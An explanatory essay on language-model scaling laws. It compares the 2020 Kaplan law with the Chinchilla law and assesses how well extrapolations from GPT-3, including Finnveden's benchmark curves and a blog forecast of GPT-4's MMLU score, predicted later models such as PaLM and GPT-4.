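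GPT-4 used about 7,000 times the compute of the largest runs in the fixed-compute experiments, so this too is a long extrapolation. Comparing Chinchilla and Gopher, which each used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, tests the formula between these scales. The formula predicts a loss about 3% lower for Chinchilla than for Gopher, and Chinchilla's measured loss on WikiText-103, a test text drawn from Wikipedia, was about 4% lower. This agreement is only rough evidence for the formula, because Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm, and its training data, which was four times as large, may have included more of the test passages.

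### Why the 2020 law divided compute badly

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out an apparent oddity in Kaplan and colleagues' advice. They recommended putting most new compute into parameters, even though their exponent for data is higher than their exponent for parameters, which means adding text should reduce the loss faster.

The explanation is that they derived the advice from a different fit, which describes loss over the course of a training run:

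L = (Nc / N)^0.077 + (Sc / S)^0.76

S is the number of training steps, and Nc and Sc are constants. The extra loss from stopping early shrinks quickly as steps increase, with an exponent of 0.76, while the extra loss from using a small model shrinks slowly as the model grows. For a given amount of compute, it is therefore better to train a larger model and stop early. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the best time to stop is when the loss is about 10% above the value it would eventually reach.

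This reasoning requires accurate measurements of how good a model is when its training stops early, and Hoffmann and colleagues think the 2020 experiments did not provide them. Researchers normally lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, as a run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues trained their models for a fixed 250,000 steps, about 130 billion tokens, and used losses measured along the way. A model 30 billion tokens into such a run still has a high learning rate, so its loss is worse than if the run had been planned to end there. The error is larger for earlier measurements, so short runs looked less effective than they are, and the best model size seemed to rise faster with compute than it does.

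Kaplan and colleagues tried different learning-rate schedules and reported that the results "at convergence" hardly changed. But that comparison concerns models at the end of training, and they advised stopping well before then.

A second reason, according to Hoffmann and colleagues, is that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of the 2022 models had more than 500 million. The relation between compute and the best model size curves slightly as models grow, so a line fitted to small models predicts the wrong best size for large ones.

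They also tested the two rules against each other. At 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan and colleagues' rule gives a best size of 4.68 billion parameters, and their own gives 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size with that compute, and the smaller one reached a lower loss. The two sizes differ by a factor of only 1.6 at that budget, but the gap widens as compute grows.

### How much compute the mistake cost

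*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates how much following the Chinchilla law instead of the 2020 law reduces the compute needed. For a series of compute budgets, it takes the lowest loss possible under the 2020 law and calculates the least compute that would reach that loss with Chinchilla's split between parameters and tokens. The reduction is 1.75-fold at GPT-2's scale and 4-fold at PaLM's, or 0.24 to 0.6 orders of magnitude. GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter and PaLM 1.44, close to the ratio recommended in 2020.

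The Chinchilla formula gives a similar reduction in compute for GPT-3. A run with 20 tokens per parameter could have reached GPT-3's reducible loss of 0.31 with about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 40% of what OpenAI used.

Developers made this worse after GPT-3 by enlarging models without training them on more text. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and was trained on 270 billion tokens, slightly fewer than GPT-3. It used 2.7 times GPT-3's compute, but the Chinchilla formula gives it a reducible loss of 0.30, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.

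OpenAI would have used its compute much less efficiently if it had followed the 2020 compute law all the way to GPT-4. With about 7 trillion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the Chinchilla formula gives a reducible loss of 0.23, the same as PaLM's, though PaLM used an eighth of the compute. A run with 20 tokens per parameter would reach that loss with 1/24 of GPT-4's compute (1.4 orders of magnitude less). The factor of 24 is rough, because the formula was fitted to models of at most 16 billion parameters, and no developer has published a 7-trillion-parameter model trained on so little text.

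A forecaster relying on the 2020 law could therefore be wrong in two opposite directions. The law has no floor, so it overstates how far the total loss will fall. It also overstates the compute needed to reach a given model quality, because developers of the best-known models of 2020 and 2021 divided compute inefficiently between parameters and training data, and a forecaster would have taken those models as typical. Correcting that division was worth two to four times as much compute. At the rate the largest runs were growing, a fourfold overestimate of the compute needed makes a forecast 10 to 12 months late.

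The better division of compute between parameters and tokens accounts for only a small part of the predicted improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If GPT-4 had kept GPT-3's 1.7 tokens per parameter, the extra compute alone would have lowered the predicted reducible loss from 0.31 to 0.17, compared with 0.14 at 20 tokens per parameter. The curve is so flat at this scale that closing the 0.03 gap without changing the ratio would take about three times as much compute.

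### How well the Chinchilla law has held up

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the law, reports that other groups have also found that text and parameters should grow at about the same rate. It adds that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for high-quality text.

The exact constants are less certain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) rederives the best ratio of training tokens to parameters, which is constant only if the exponents for parameters and text are equal. If both are about 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires the constant for text to be 2.85 times the constant for parameters. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the two constants are almost the same (406.4 and 410.7) and the exponents differ, so the best ratio is well above 20 and rises with compute.

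The 2022 paper has the same discrepancy in its tables. For a model with 280 billion parameters, the fitted formula gives an optimum of 20 trillion tokens, while the other two methods give 6 to 7 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues also give uncertainty ranges for the exponent that describes how the best model size grows with compute, which are 0.454 to 0.455 for the formula and 0.462 to 0.534 for the fixed-compute experiments. The formula's range is implausibly narrow, since the methods disagree by much more than its width.

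The predicted loss barely depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters. At GPT-4's compute, the formula gives a reducible loss of 0.149 with 10 tokens per parameter, 0.144 with 20 and 0.139 with 70. Kaplan and colleagues had found something similar with their own formula, where a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. The ratios developers chose in 2020 and 2021 hurt their models as much as they did because they were off by more than a factor of ten.

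The floor matters much more. The 1.69 comes from extrapolating a fit to infinitely large models and infinite text, so no experiment can measure it directly. If the true floor were 1.64 and the total loss at GPT-4's compute were still 1.83, the reducible loss would be 0.19 instead of 0.14, about a third higher. Such an error would be hard to detect from models at GPT-3's scale and below, because a slightly lower floor with slightly slower improvement fits their losses nearly as well.

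### What a correct loss forecast tells the forecaster

With a good loss forecast, a developer can judge whether a planned run is worth its cost and how to divide the compute. The forecast also carries over to other kinds of text. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and tested them on books, Wikipedia and other sources, and the loss on each fell along with the loss on web pages, with a nearly constant gap between them.

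By the Chinchilla formula, the total loss falls from 2.00 for GPT-3 to 1.83 for GPT-4, a drop of 8%, while the reducible loss, the part above the floor that no model can get below, falls by more than half. Neither figure measures how much better GPT-4 will seem to a user, but a thought experiment by Kaplan and colleagues shows why the second may matter more. Suppose someone adds a string of random tokens to every test passage. No model can predict them, so every model's loss rises by the same amount and the percentage differences between models shrink, though no model has become any worse. The reducible loss does not change. They suggested that even a small decrease in it could mean a large improvement in quality. A forecaster who looked only at the total loss could have concluded that GPT-4 would be slightly better than GPT-3.

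The average loss also doesn't show which abilities improve. Kaplan and colleagues compared its decline to economic growth, which can be smooth for decades without showing which technologies are behind it. A model can lower its average loss by predicting common words slightly better or by learning to finish a calculation, and the average may fall by the same amount either way. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* therefore breaks the loss into components and measures how each one changes as models grow.

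Predicting abilities from loss also assumes that models with the same loss are about equally capable, which *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* accepts as a good approximation. The Chinchilla result makes this assumption matter more, because GPT-3 was trained on little text for its size, and the better-balanced models that followed were trained on far more text per parameter.

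## What did extrapolating GPT-3's results predict for later models?

The loss formulas don't predict GPT-4's test scores directly. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), the researcher Lukas Finnveden estimated how test scores would rise with compute. He fitted the GPT-3 models' scores against their losses, extended the curves to losses that no model had reached, and used a scaling law to estimate the compute needed for each loss. He concluded that models would need at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute to come close to the maximum test scores, and more probably 100,000 to a million times.

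Finnveden later added PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4 to the graph, and all three were close to the trend on average. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because he could place GPT-4 on only four tests and had by then changed the scaling law he used.

### Eleven categories on one scale

Brown and colleagues sorted the tests in the GPT-3 paper into 11 categories and published scores for all eight models. The categories include translation, question answering, common sense reasoning, reading comprehension, arithmetic and unscrambling words. In "cloze and completion" tests, the model supplies the word or sentence that finishes a passage. SuperGLUE is a standard suite of eight language tests. In ANLI, the model judges whether a statement fits a description, and the test's makers paid people to write questions that fooled the language models of the day.

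Raw percentages on such different tests are hard to compare, since guessing earns half marks on a two-option test and almost nothing in translation. Finnveden therefore rescaled every score:

normalized score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

Chance is the score from answering at random or always giving the most common answer. Where researchers had measured human performance, he put the maximum about 5% above it. For translation he had no good data and guessed. For example, on a four-option test where people score 90%, chance is 25% and the maximum is about 95%, so a model that scores 60% gets a normalized score of 50%.

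He then averaged the categories with equal weight. Brown and colleagues' published average counts every test equally, and it shows progress speeding up sharply at the largest model. Much of that acceleration comes from arithmetic, where scores rose sharply only at larger model sizes. Arithmetic has 10 tests, while a typical category has four or five. Weighting categories equally removes most of the acceleration, but it gives a single set of SAT analogies as much influence as all of SuperGLUE.

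Most categories then rose at similar rates and in nearly straight lines. Finnveden pointed out that this was partly a selection effect, because researchers choose tests that are neither too easy nor too hard for current models. Scores on arithmetic, word scrambling and ANLI instead stayed near chance until the models were large.

### Why he used loss and not model size

Extrapolating GPT-3's scores against parameter count would underestimate what a well-planned larger run could do. All eight GPT-3 models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the smallest had 2,400 tokens per parameter and the largest had 1.7. This made the small models unusually good for their size, which flattens the curve. A developer with more compute would also train on more text.

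Loss avoids this problem because it reflects both the model's size and the amount of training text. Finnveden read each model's loss off a chart in the GPT-3 paper, plotted the scores against it, and used a formula from Kaplan and colleagues to convert lower losses into parameters, tokens and FLOP.

The method assumes that models with the same loss are about equally capable. It would fail if, at the same loss, small models trained on a lot of text did systematically better or worse on the tests than large models trained on little. The GPT-3 results can't be used to check this, because each loss in the data comes from only one combination of model size and amount of text. Finnveden was comfortable with the assumption and expected deviations on individual tests to average out. The mismatch between GPT-3 and Gopher on MMLU suggests that deviations on individual tests can be large.

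He plotted the logarithm of the loss, which is linear in the logarithm of compute because loss is a power of compute. In the version of the 2020 law he used, the best amount of text grows as the 0.74 power of model size, so loss falls as about 1 / C^0.044, where C is compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 10% and moves a model the same distance along the axis.

That axis is less useful at its far end. Six more orders of magnitude of compute would lower the loss to about 55% of its starting value, from roughly 1.8 at GPT-3's compute to 1.0, but the loss may well reach its irreducible floor before then. Finnveden foresaw this problem. He expected scores to keep improving with compute much as before even if the loss curve started to flatten, because he thought the steady relation was between the reducible parts of the loss and the test error. So in the region that matters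 most for the forecast, his loss axis is effectively a compute axis.

### Straight lines and sigmoids

Finnveden expected each score to follow an S-shaped curve, starting at chance, rising quickly as models picked up useful rules of thumb, and then slowly approaching the maximum. With noisy data, it is hard to tell where such a curve will bend without many points past the bend, which he did not have. He therefore fitted both a straight line and a sigmoid that runs from 0% to 100% and is steepest at 50%.

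Written in terms of compute, the sigmoid is

s / (1 − s) = (C / C₅₀)^k

where s is the normalized score, C₅₀ is the compute at which it reaches 50%, and k sets the steepness. The left side is the odds of success, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by the same number. If that number is three, successive tenfold increases take a score from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 96%. A straight line through the three middle values would reach 100% where the sigmoid is only at 90%.

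Finnveden thought the straight lines would be too optimistic above about 90% and preferred the sigmoids as a middle estimate. He suspected the sigmoids were more likely to be too low than too high, because fitting them meant assuming progress would soon slow, while the measured points still looked straight. He left ANLI, arithmetic and scrambling out of the straight-line fits, but only ANLI out of the sigmoid fits.

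### The forecast of 2020

GPT-3 itself was in line with what the smaller models suggested, which Finnveden took as a sign that the trend was unlikely to stop suddenly. From the curves he drew these conclusions:

- Near-maximum scores across the tests were at least about three orders of magnitude of compute away, at a cost of around $1 billion at 2020 prices. A hundredfold increase that got there at once would have surprised him somewhat, but a second hundredfold increase might do it.
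- If developers simply kept enlarging the same kind of model, near-maximum scores were more likely than not after five to six orders of magnitude, or $100 billion to $1 trillion.
- Better software, set against possible bottlenecks such as a shortage of text, might take about one order of magnitude off the second figure. Cheaper hardware over the following five to ten years might bring the cost down to between $1 billion and $10 billion.

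Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year after GPT-3's publication in May 2020. At that rate, an increase of three orders of magnitude would take until between autumn 2024 and spring 2025, and five to six orders until between 2027 and 2030.

GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is less than the hundredfold increase that Finnveden thought unlikely to beat many of the tests. His forecast therefore implied that a model of GPT-4's size would clearly improve on GPT-3 but still be far from the maximum scores. On HellaSwag, at least, GPT-4 came close to the maximum, scoring 95.3%.

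The conversion from loss to compute added some uncertainty, but less than the choice of curve did. Kaplan and colleagues published two sets of constants, and the set that Finnveden did not use would have raised his compute figures two- to fivefold. OpenAI had also used about six times the minimum compute that his formula gave for GPT-3's loss, and he took six as a rough limit on how far the formula would underestimate future needs. The choice of curve made the difference between "at least three" and "five to six" orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 100 to 1,000.

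He also considered whether there would be enough text. He estimated that the Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text, held a little over a trillion tokens, and he thought developers could get at least ten times that much with books, other web pages and perhaps video. GPT-4 would have needed about 8 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio, so the supply he expected was just about enough.

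Finnveden thought a model that scored near the top of these tests could be adapted to customer service, scheduling and routine research assistance, but that this would probably not be enough to automate most economic activity. He also thought the tests gave little direct evidence about long-term planning or original science. The 11 categories included nothing like a bar exam, so readers of the forecast would have had to guess separately whether GPT-4 would pass one.

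### Adding PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

Finnveden returned to the graph in April 2022 with *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* and in May 2023 with the last post in the *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* series, which covers PaLM-2 and GPT-4. The tests in the GPT-4 row are the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of grade-school science questions; WinoGrande, a pronoun test; DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic; and HellaSwag.

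| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Above trend | On trend | Below trend | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | SuperGLUE | common sense, reading | cloze and completion, Winograd, question answering | on trend |
| PaLM-2 | about 7 × 10²⁴ | as for PaLM | as for PaLM | as for PaLM | close to trend |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | ARC | HellaSwag | WinoGrande, DROP | on trend |

PaLM was the cleanest test of Finnveden's extrapolations because he had fitted the sigmoids only to the GPT-3 models. PaLM did much better than GPT-3 on ANLI, a benchmark he had refused to extrapolate, though he did not find the gain surprising for a sigmoid. He considered PaLM a little below trend overall, since two years of better training methods should have raised its performance above a line fitted to GPT-3.

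Finnveden may have placed PaLM too far right on the graph, which would make its scores look worse against the trend. He used measured losses for the GPT-3 models, but Google had not published PaLM's loss, so he calculated it with a formula from the model's size and training text. GPT-3's measured loss was slightly worse than the formula implied. If the same was true of PaLM, it belongs further left, where the trend predicts lower scores.

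PaLM was also an easy case. It used only eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and Google split that compute between parameters and text in nearly the same way. It therefore tested whether the score curves continued, but hardly tested whether loss can be used to predict one model's scores from another's when their ratios of parameters to training text are very different.

Chinchilla's scaling law had just appeared, and readers asked how it affected the forecast. One overlaid the two laws' curves and estimated by eye that a result needing 10²⁷ FLOP under the old law would need only 10²⁵ under the new one. Finnveden objected that his extrapolation already assumed faster growth in text than the curve in that comparison did. He tried to do the calculation himself but could not, because the two teams' losses are not comparable.

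By 2023 he had a way around this. He took the measured loss of each GPT-3 model, used the 2020 formula to find the combination of parameters and tokens that would reach it with the least compute, and put that combination into the Chinchilla formula to get a reducible loss. He didn't use the models' real sizes and token counts because that would have assumed the small models got the full benefit of 300 billion tokens, and he doubted that OpenAI's training settings had made this possible. The two methods differ by a factor of about 4 in compute for the smallest model and 1.6 for GPT-3.

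For PaLM-2 he relied on a leak, reported by CNBC, that the model had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Google had also published only one-shot scores, which come from prompts with one solved example, so he compared them with the one-shot scores of GPT-3 and PaLM. He put the plausible range of equivalent compute at 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. PaLM-2 was slightly above trend at the low figure and slightly below it at the high one, so the scores did not help him choose between the two figures, which differ by a factor of 3.6, or about ten months' growth in compute.

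GPT-4's position on Finnveden's graphs was based on Epoch AI's estimate that its training used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and on the assumption that OpenAI had split that compute between model size and training data optimally, according to the Chinchilla law. OpenAI had reported results on only four of the more than 20 tests in the graphs.

### How much the match is worth

The average is a noisy measurement because it covers only four tests, with one above the line, two below and one on it. The larger problem is that the tests were nearly saturated. Near the top of a sigmoid, a big difference in compute makes a small difference in score, so a forecast can be within a few points of the right score and still be years off on when a model will reach it. In reply to a reader, Finnveden estimated from the updated graph that an average of 90% was about one order of magnitude of compute away and 95% about three.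 By that estimate, going from 90% to 95% would take about 100 times as much compute, or about three years at the rate the largest runs were growing.

The guessed maximums also matter more when scores are near the top. Suppose people score 94% on a two-option test, so Finnveden's rule gives a maximum of 99%, and a model scores 90%. Its normalized score is 82%. If some questions are so ambiguous that the real maximum is 94%, the normalized score is 91%, and the model's odds in the sigmoid formula more than double. In the 2022 post, Finnveden listed these maximums among the hunches behind the graph and wrote that he expected newer, harder tests such as MMLU to be more informative.

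GPT-4's scores were also compared with an updated version of the 2020 forecast, which by May 2023 used the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law and PaLM's scores as well as GPT-3's. Finnveden noted that the new law predicts faster progress even without new data, so the 2020 forecast must have predicted lower scores at GPT-4's compute. By the Chinchilla formula, the model that his version of the 2020 law recommends at that compute would be no better than one trained with about a quarter as much compute and a balance of parameters and data. Someone using the original graph would have overestimated the compute needed for GPT-4's scores by a factor of about four, and expected those scores 10 to 12 months later than they arrived.

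GPT-4 was below the trend if OpenAI used twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, and above it if OpenAI used half as much. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule out either possibility.

Finnveden thought GPT-4 should have beaten the line, because OpenAI had improved its methods in the three years since GPT-3 and had fine-tuned GPT-4 after the main training run. He concluded that GPT-4 was perhaps a little below trend for the compute it used. Fine-tuning is a weaker reason than it may seem, because OpenAI found that post-training made no average difference on multiple-choice exam questions, and three of the four tests are multiple choice. But the better methods still suggest that the match came partly from errors that cancelled. Algorithmic progress would have raised GPT-4's scores relative to the line, and something else would have lowered them, such as tests with little room left for improvement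 or an overestimate of its compute.

### The objection to sigmoids

Under the 2023 post, a co-author of a paper on scaling curves objected that sigmoids do not extrapolate accurately. The paper, by Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposes a different curve for almost any measure of performance. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line. A broken power law is a chain of straight segments with different slopes, joined by smooth bends. With one bend, or "break", the formula is

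error = a + b × C^(−c₀) × (1 + (C / d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here a is the error that no amount of compute removes, b sets the height of the curve, c₀ is the slope before the break, d is the compute at which the break occurs, c₁ is the change in slope, and f sets how gradual the bend is. Each further break adds another factor of the same form. C can also stand for the amount of text or the number of parameters.

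Finnveden's sigmoid turns out to be a special case. Set a and c₀ to zero, b to one, and c₁ to 1/f, and the formula becomes

error = 1 / (1 + (C / d)^c₁)

which is the sigmoid again, with d as the compute at the halfway point. The restriction that does the damage is c₁ = 1/f. It ties the speed at which a model approaches the maximum to the speed at which it left chance, while the broken power law lets the two differ.

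For example, the earlier sigmoid rises from 50% to 75%, 90% and 96% over three tenfold increases in compute. If the trend instead breaks at 50%, and each later tenfold increase removes only a third of the remaining error, the scores are 67%, 78% and 85%. Both curves can agree on every point below 50%, so a forecaster who had only those points could not choose between them.

Caballero and colleagues compared their formula, a broken power law, with four older ones on a public collection of scaling results. They fitted each formula to the smaller training runs and measured its error on larger ones. The broken power law was the most accurate on 75% of 20 language tasks, and the next best formulas on 10%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed one of the older formulas, a sigmoid with one extra constant, in 2022, and it was the most accurate on none of the language tasks.

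These results bear on Finnveden's graph only indirectly. Ten of the 20 tasks were tests like his, and those ten came from five tests of a single model with 262 million parameters, plotted against the amount of training text. The errors were small for every formula. On those ten tasks, the near-sigmoid was off by at most about 3% of the error rate and the broken power law by at most about 1%. The ranking is real, but it does not show how wrong a sigmoid would be two orders of magnitude past the data.

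In a more relevant check, Caballero and colleagues used the same GPT-3 results as Finnveden. They fitted their formula to the seven smaller models and predicted the score of the largest, which has over ten times as many parameters as the next largest. This worked on the examples they showed, but they wrote that scores on many other tests vary so much between training runs that a good fit would take considerably more than seven points. With one break, their formula has six constants to estimate, compared with two for the sigmoid.

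Finnveden made the same complaint in his reply. The points on his graphs looked too noisy to him to extrapolate a line from the last few. He suggested treating the top half of each curve as a separate segment and fitting a power law only to scores above roughly 50%. He thought the objection might amount to a claim that a model's progress near chance is little guide to its progress near the maximum, which he found plausible. The co-author pointed him to a procedure in the paper's appendix that holds back the largest of the available points, uses them to choose the number of breaks, and discards early points if necessary, which is a substantial loss when there are only eight.

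Caballero and colleagues also fitted their curve to OpenAI's published graph of loss on its internal code, and extrapolated from the small models to GPT-4 over more than five orders of magnitude of compute. This supports predicting loss from compute, but it is not evidence about test scores, which are harder to predict.

Even a better formula cannot predict a break that the data don't yet show. Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers, a task where performance starts to improve abruptly at around 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. In a noise-free simulation, they still needed points up to 415, almost exactly where the break occurs. So the eight GPT-3 models could not have revealed a sharp break at, say, 50 times GPT-3's compute, whichever curve Finnveden had chosen for his forecast.

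*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticizes both kinds of curve because, like most methods, they give a single best fit with no range around it, even though extrapolation is inherently uncertain. Finnveden had a range of three to six orders of magnitude, but he set it by judgment, and it spans several years of growth in compute.

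## How closely was GPT-4 itself predicted?

Finnveden placed GPT-4 on his graph only after its release. Two other forecasts were made before any of its scores were public. *GPT-4 Predictions*, the February 2023 blog post, combined published scaling laws with a guess about OpenAI's hardware, and its MMLU forecast was about 7 points too low. OpenAI extrapolated from its own small models and closely predicted GPT-4's loss and its results on most of HumanEval.

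### From hardware to an exam score

The post's author reached an MMLU score in four steps:

1. **Compute.** The author assumed that OpenAI had used 2,000 to 15,000 Nvidia A100 chips for one to six months, each sustaining 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A simulation over those ranges gave a median of 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, equivalent to about 5,500 chips running for two and a half months.
2. **Size and text.** Using DeepMind's Chinchilla results, the author settled on 4 trillion tokens and 175 billion parameters, the same size as GPT-3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that GPT-4 would not be much bigger.
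3. **Loss.** The Chinchilla formula adds 0.061 for limited size and 0.122 for limited text to its floor of 1.69, which gives 1.873.
4. **Score.** The author drew a straight line through the calculated losses and MMLU scores of GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters), GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. A least-squares fit to those five points is MMLU = 459 − 203 × loss, so each fall of 0.01 in the loss adds about two points. At a loss of 1.873 it gives 78.9%.

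*Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, written a few days after GPT-4 came out, compares the forecasts with what OpenAI had disclosed. It gives the MMLU forecast as 79.4%, half a point above the figure in the original post.

| | Forecast, February 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Release | May 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
| Training compute | 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Epoch AI's estimate at the time) |
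| Input | text only | text and images |
| Context length | 8,192 tokens | 8,192 tokens, or 32,768 in a second version |
| MMLU | 79.4% | 86.4% |

The predicted release date was the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. The author guessed the context length, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, by continuing the doubling from 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 to 4,096 for GPT-3.5. The author called the forecast that GPT-4 would be text-only the most obviously wrong one. A reader had objected to it before the release, citing press reports that GPT-4 would handle images.

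Nobody outside OpenAI can check the loss forecast, because OpenAI's chart shows loss only on its own code, at about 1.2 bits per word. The author converted this to 1.73 in the natural-logarithm units that the Chinchilla formula uses, but divided by ln 2 instead of multiplying, and the correct figure is about 0.83. The author then set the chart aside and assumed a true loss of 1.85, found by fitting loss to MMLU score and reading off the value at GPT-4's 86.4%. The match between the forecast of 1.87 and the assumed 1.85 therefore restates the MMLU comparison in different units and is not separate evidence that the scaling law worked.

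### How much of the miss came from the compute estimate?

Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute was 3.9 times the author's median prediction. Judging by the quartiles in the post, that estimate fell at about the 95th percentile of the author's distribution. Better use of public information would have improved the prediction. Microsoft had announced in May 2020 that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors, and 10,000 A100s running for six months would perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

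To see how much this mattered, we can keep the author's formula and line and change only the compute. The second and third rows below assume 20 tokens per parameter.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | MMLU from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 × 10²⁴ (the model in the post) | 175 billion | 4 trillion | 1.873 | 78.9% |
| 5.63 × 10²⁴ (the post's estimate) | 217 billion | 4.3 trillion | 1.866 | 80.3% |
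| 2.2 × 10²⁵ (Epoch AI's estimate) | 428 billion | 8.6 trillion | 1.833 | 86.9% |

The first row differs from the second because a model with 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens uses only three quarters of the compute the author estimated. Using all of the estimated compute adds 1.4 points, and correcting the fourfold error in that estimate adds another 6.6. This brings the prediction to half a point above GPT-4's actual score, so the compute error is enough to explain nearly all of the original miss.

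The author suspected a different cause, that the method ignored algorithmic progress. The numbers can be explained without that cause, but they are too imprecise to rule it out, because the line fits the data loosely. GPT-3 scored almost 9 points below it and Gopher almost 6 points above. With so few models and so much scatter, a standard 95% prediction interval around 78.9% extends about 26 points in each direction. Leaving out GPT-J raises the line's prediction at Epoch's compute estimate from 87% to 93%. The line also can't hold at much higher compute, since it reaches 100% at about 55 times GPT-4's compute and keeps rising.

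The corrected forecast was therefore within a point of GPT-4's score partly by luck. A forecaster who knew the true compute figure could reasonably have expected a score in the eighties or nineties, but would have had little reason to prefer 87% to 80% or 93%.

### An 8% error, or 50% too many mistakes?

The author called the MMLU forecast of 79.4% "fairly accurate" because it was 8.1% below the actual score of 86.4%. A reader preferred to compare error rates, and by that measure the forecast of 20.6% was about 50% above the actual 13.6%.

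The author defended the first measure by saying that the best guess before the release started from GPT-3's 43.9%, and nobody could be sure that GPT-4 would come near 100%. Another reader gave the example of something forecast to succeed 91% of the time that actually succeeds 99% of the time, so it fails one-ninth as often as predicted. The author replied that students with 91% and 99% both get an A.

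The first measure hardly separates a useful forecast from a useless one. The best published MMLU score in early 2023 was 75.2%, from Google's fine-tuned version of PaLM. A forecast of no progress beyond that score would have been only 13% off by this measure. It would have overestimated the number of wrong answers by 82%, compared with 51% for the post. The post did better, but it predicted only 4.2 of the 11.2 points by which GPT-4 broke the record.

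For estimating a model's date, the error in compute matters more than either percentage. On the author's line, the shortfall corresponds to about a factor of four in compute, or 10 to 12 months at the rate the largest training runs were growing.

### Could the post have appeared in early 2021?

The author regretted publishing only a month before GPT-4's release, and thought the same forecast would have been possible in early 2021 "without a significant loss of accuracy", because most of the data concerned models such as GPT-3. If that is right, the useful information was available two years ahead, which would make the case for retrodiction much stronger.

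The hardware step passes this test, since Nvidia had released the A100 and Microsoft had announced OpenAI's supercomputer by May 2020. The other steps fail it because the Chinchilla formula and the advice to train on far more text both date from March 2022. Most of the predicted improvement over GPT-3 came from the additional text.

The line from loss to MMLU rests on even less early data. Three of its five points, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, came between December 2021 and April 2022. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) lists MMLU results by date, and its only entries from before December 2021 are GPT-2, versions of GPT-3, and UnifiedQA, a question-answering model.

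If a forecaster in early 2021 had somehow had the Chinchilla formula, a line through the MMLU scores of GPT-2 (32.4%) and GPT-3 (43.9%) would have given about 46% for the model in the post. A line through GPT-3 and GPT-J, which came out in mid-2021, is much steeper and gives 60%. Even with the correct compute, that line gives only 65%, 21 points below GPT-4's score. The author needed evidence from 2022 of how steeply MMLU scores rise beyond GPT-3, because the 2020 results badly understate the slope.

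### OpenAI's forecast of its own model

Developers normally tune a model's training settings by trial and error, which is too expensive for a run of GPT-4's size. OpenAI therefore designed training methods whose results on small runs would carry over to large ones, and it used its forecasts to check that they did.

For the loss, it fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, c is the irreducible loss, and b is negative, so that the first term shrinks as compute grows. Runs with one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the largest in the fit, are cheap. At the chip speed assumed in the blog post, a thousand A100s would finish one in under four hours. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results, and tested it on code that was not in the training data.

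The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the match as highly accurate and includes a chart with GPT-4 on the fitted curve. OpenAI did not publish the size of the error or the values of a, b and c. The result is still strong evidence that a loss curve can continue smoothly over four orders of magnitude of compute. It is weaker evidence about other developers' models, because OpenAI had spent much of the project making its training predictable.

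Loss on code is of little interest to most users, so OpenAI also forecast the HumanEval programming test. For each problem, the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that produce a working function. OpenAI found approximately that

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants and the average runs over a set of problems. As an invented example, suppose the left side is 1.6 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 20%. If each tenfold increase in compute halves it, the pass rate rises to 45%, then 67%, then 82%. The pass rate climbs steeply and then levels off, while the quantity in the formula falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes, which is what makes it easy to extrapolate.

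For this fit, which used models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the small models did on them. OpenAI plotted the results for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It wrote that the predictions for four other groups were almost as good, but that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. This may be because the formula, unlike the one for loss, has no constant term and so implies that pass rates approach 100% as compute grows. A few easy problems with a lasting source of failure, such as an ambiguous description, would be enough to make its prediction too high.

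The omission of the hardest problems is a bigger limitation. Measuring a pass rate of one in 100,000 takes hundreds of thousands of attempts, and OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model could solve at least once in a large number of tries. The method extrapolates from small models' results, so it works only for skills that those models already have to a slight degree. A forecaster in 2019 would most have wanted to know about the skills that small models lacked entirely.

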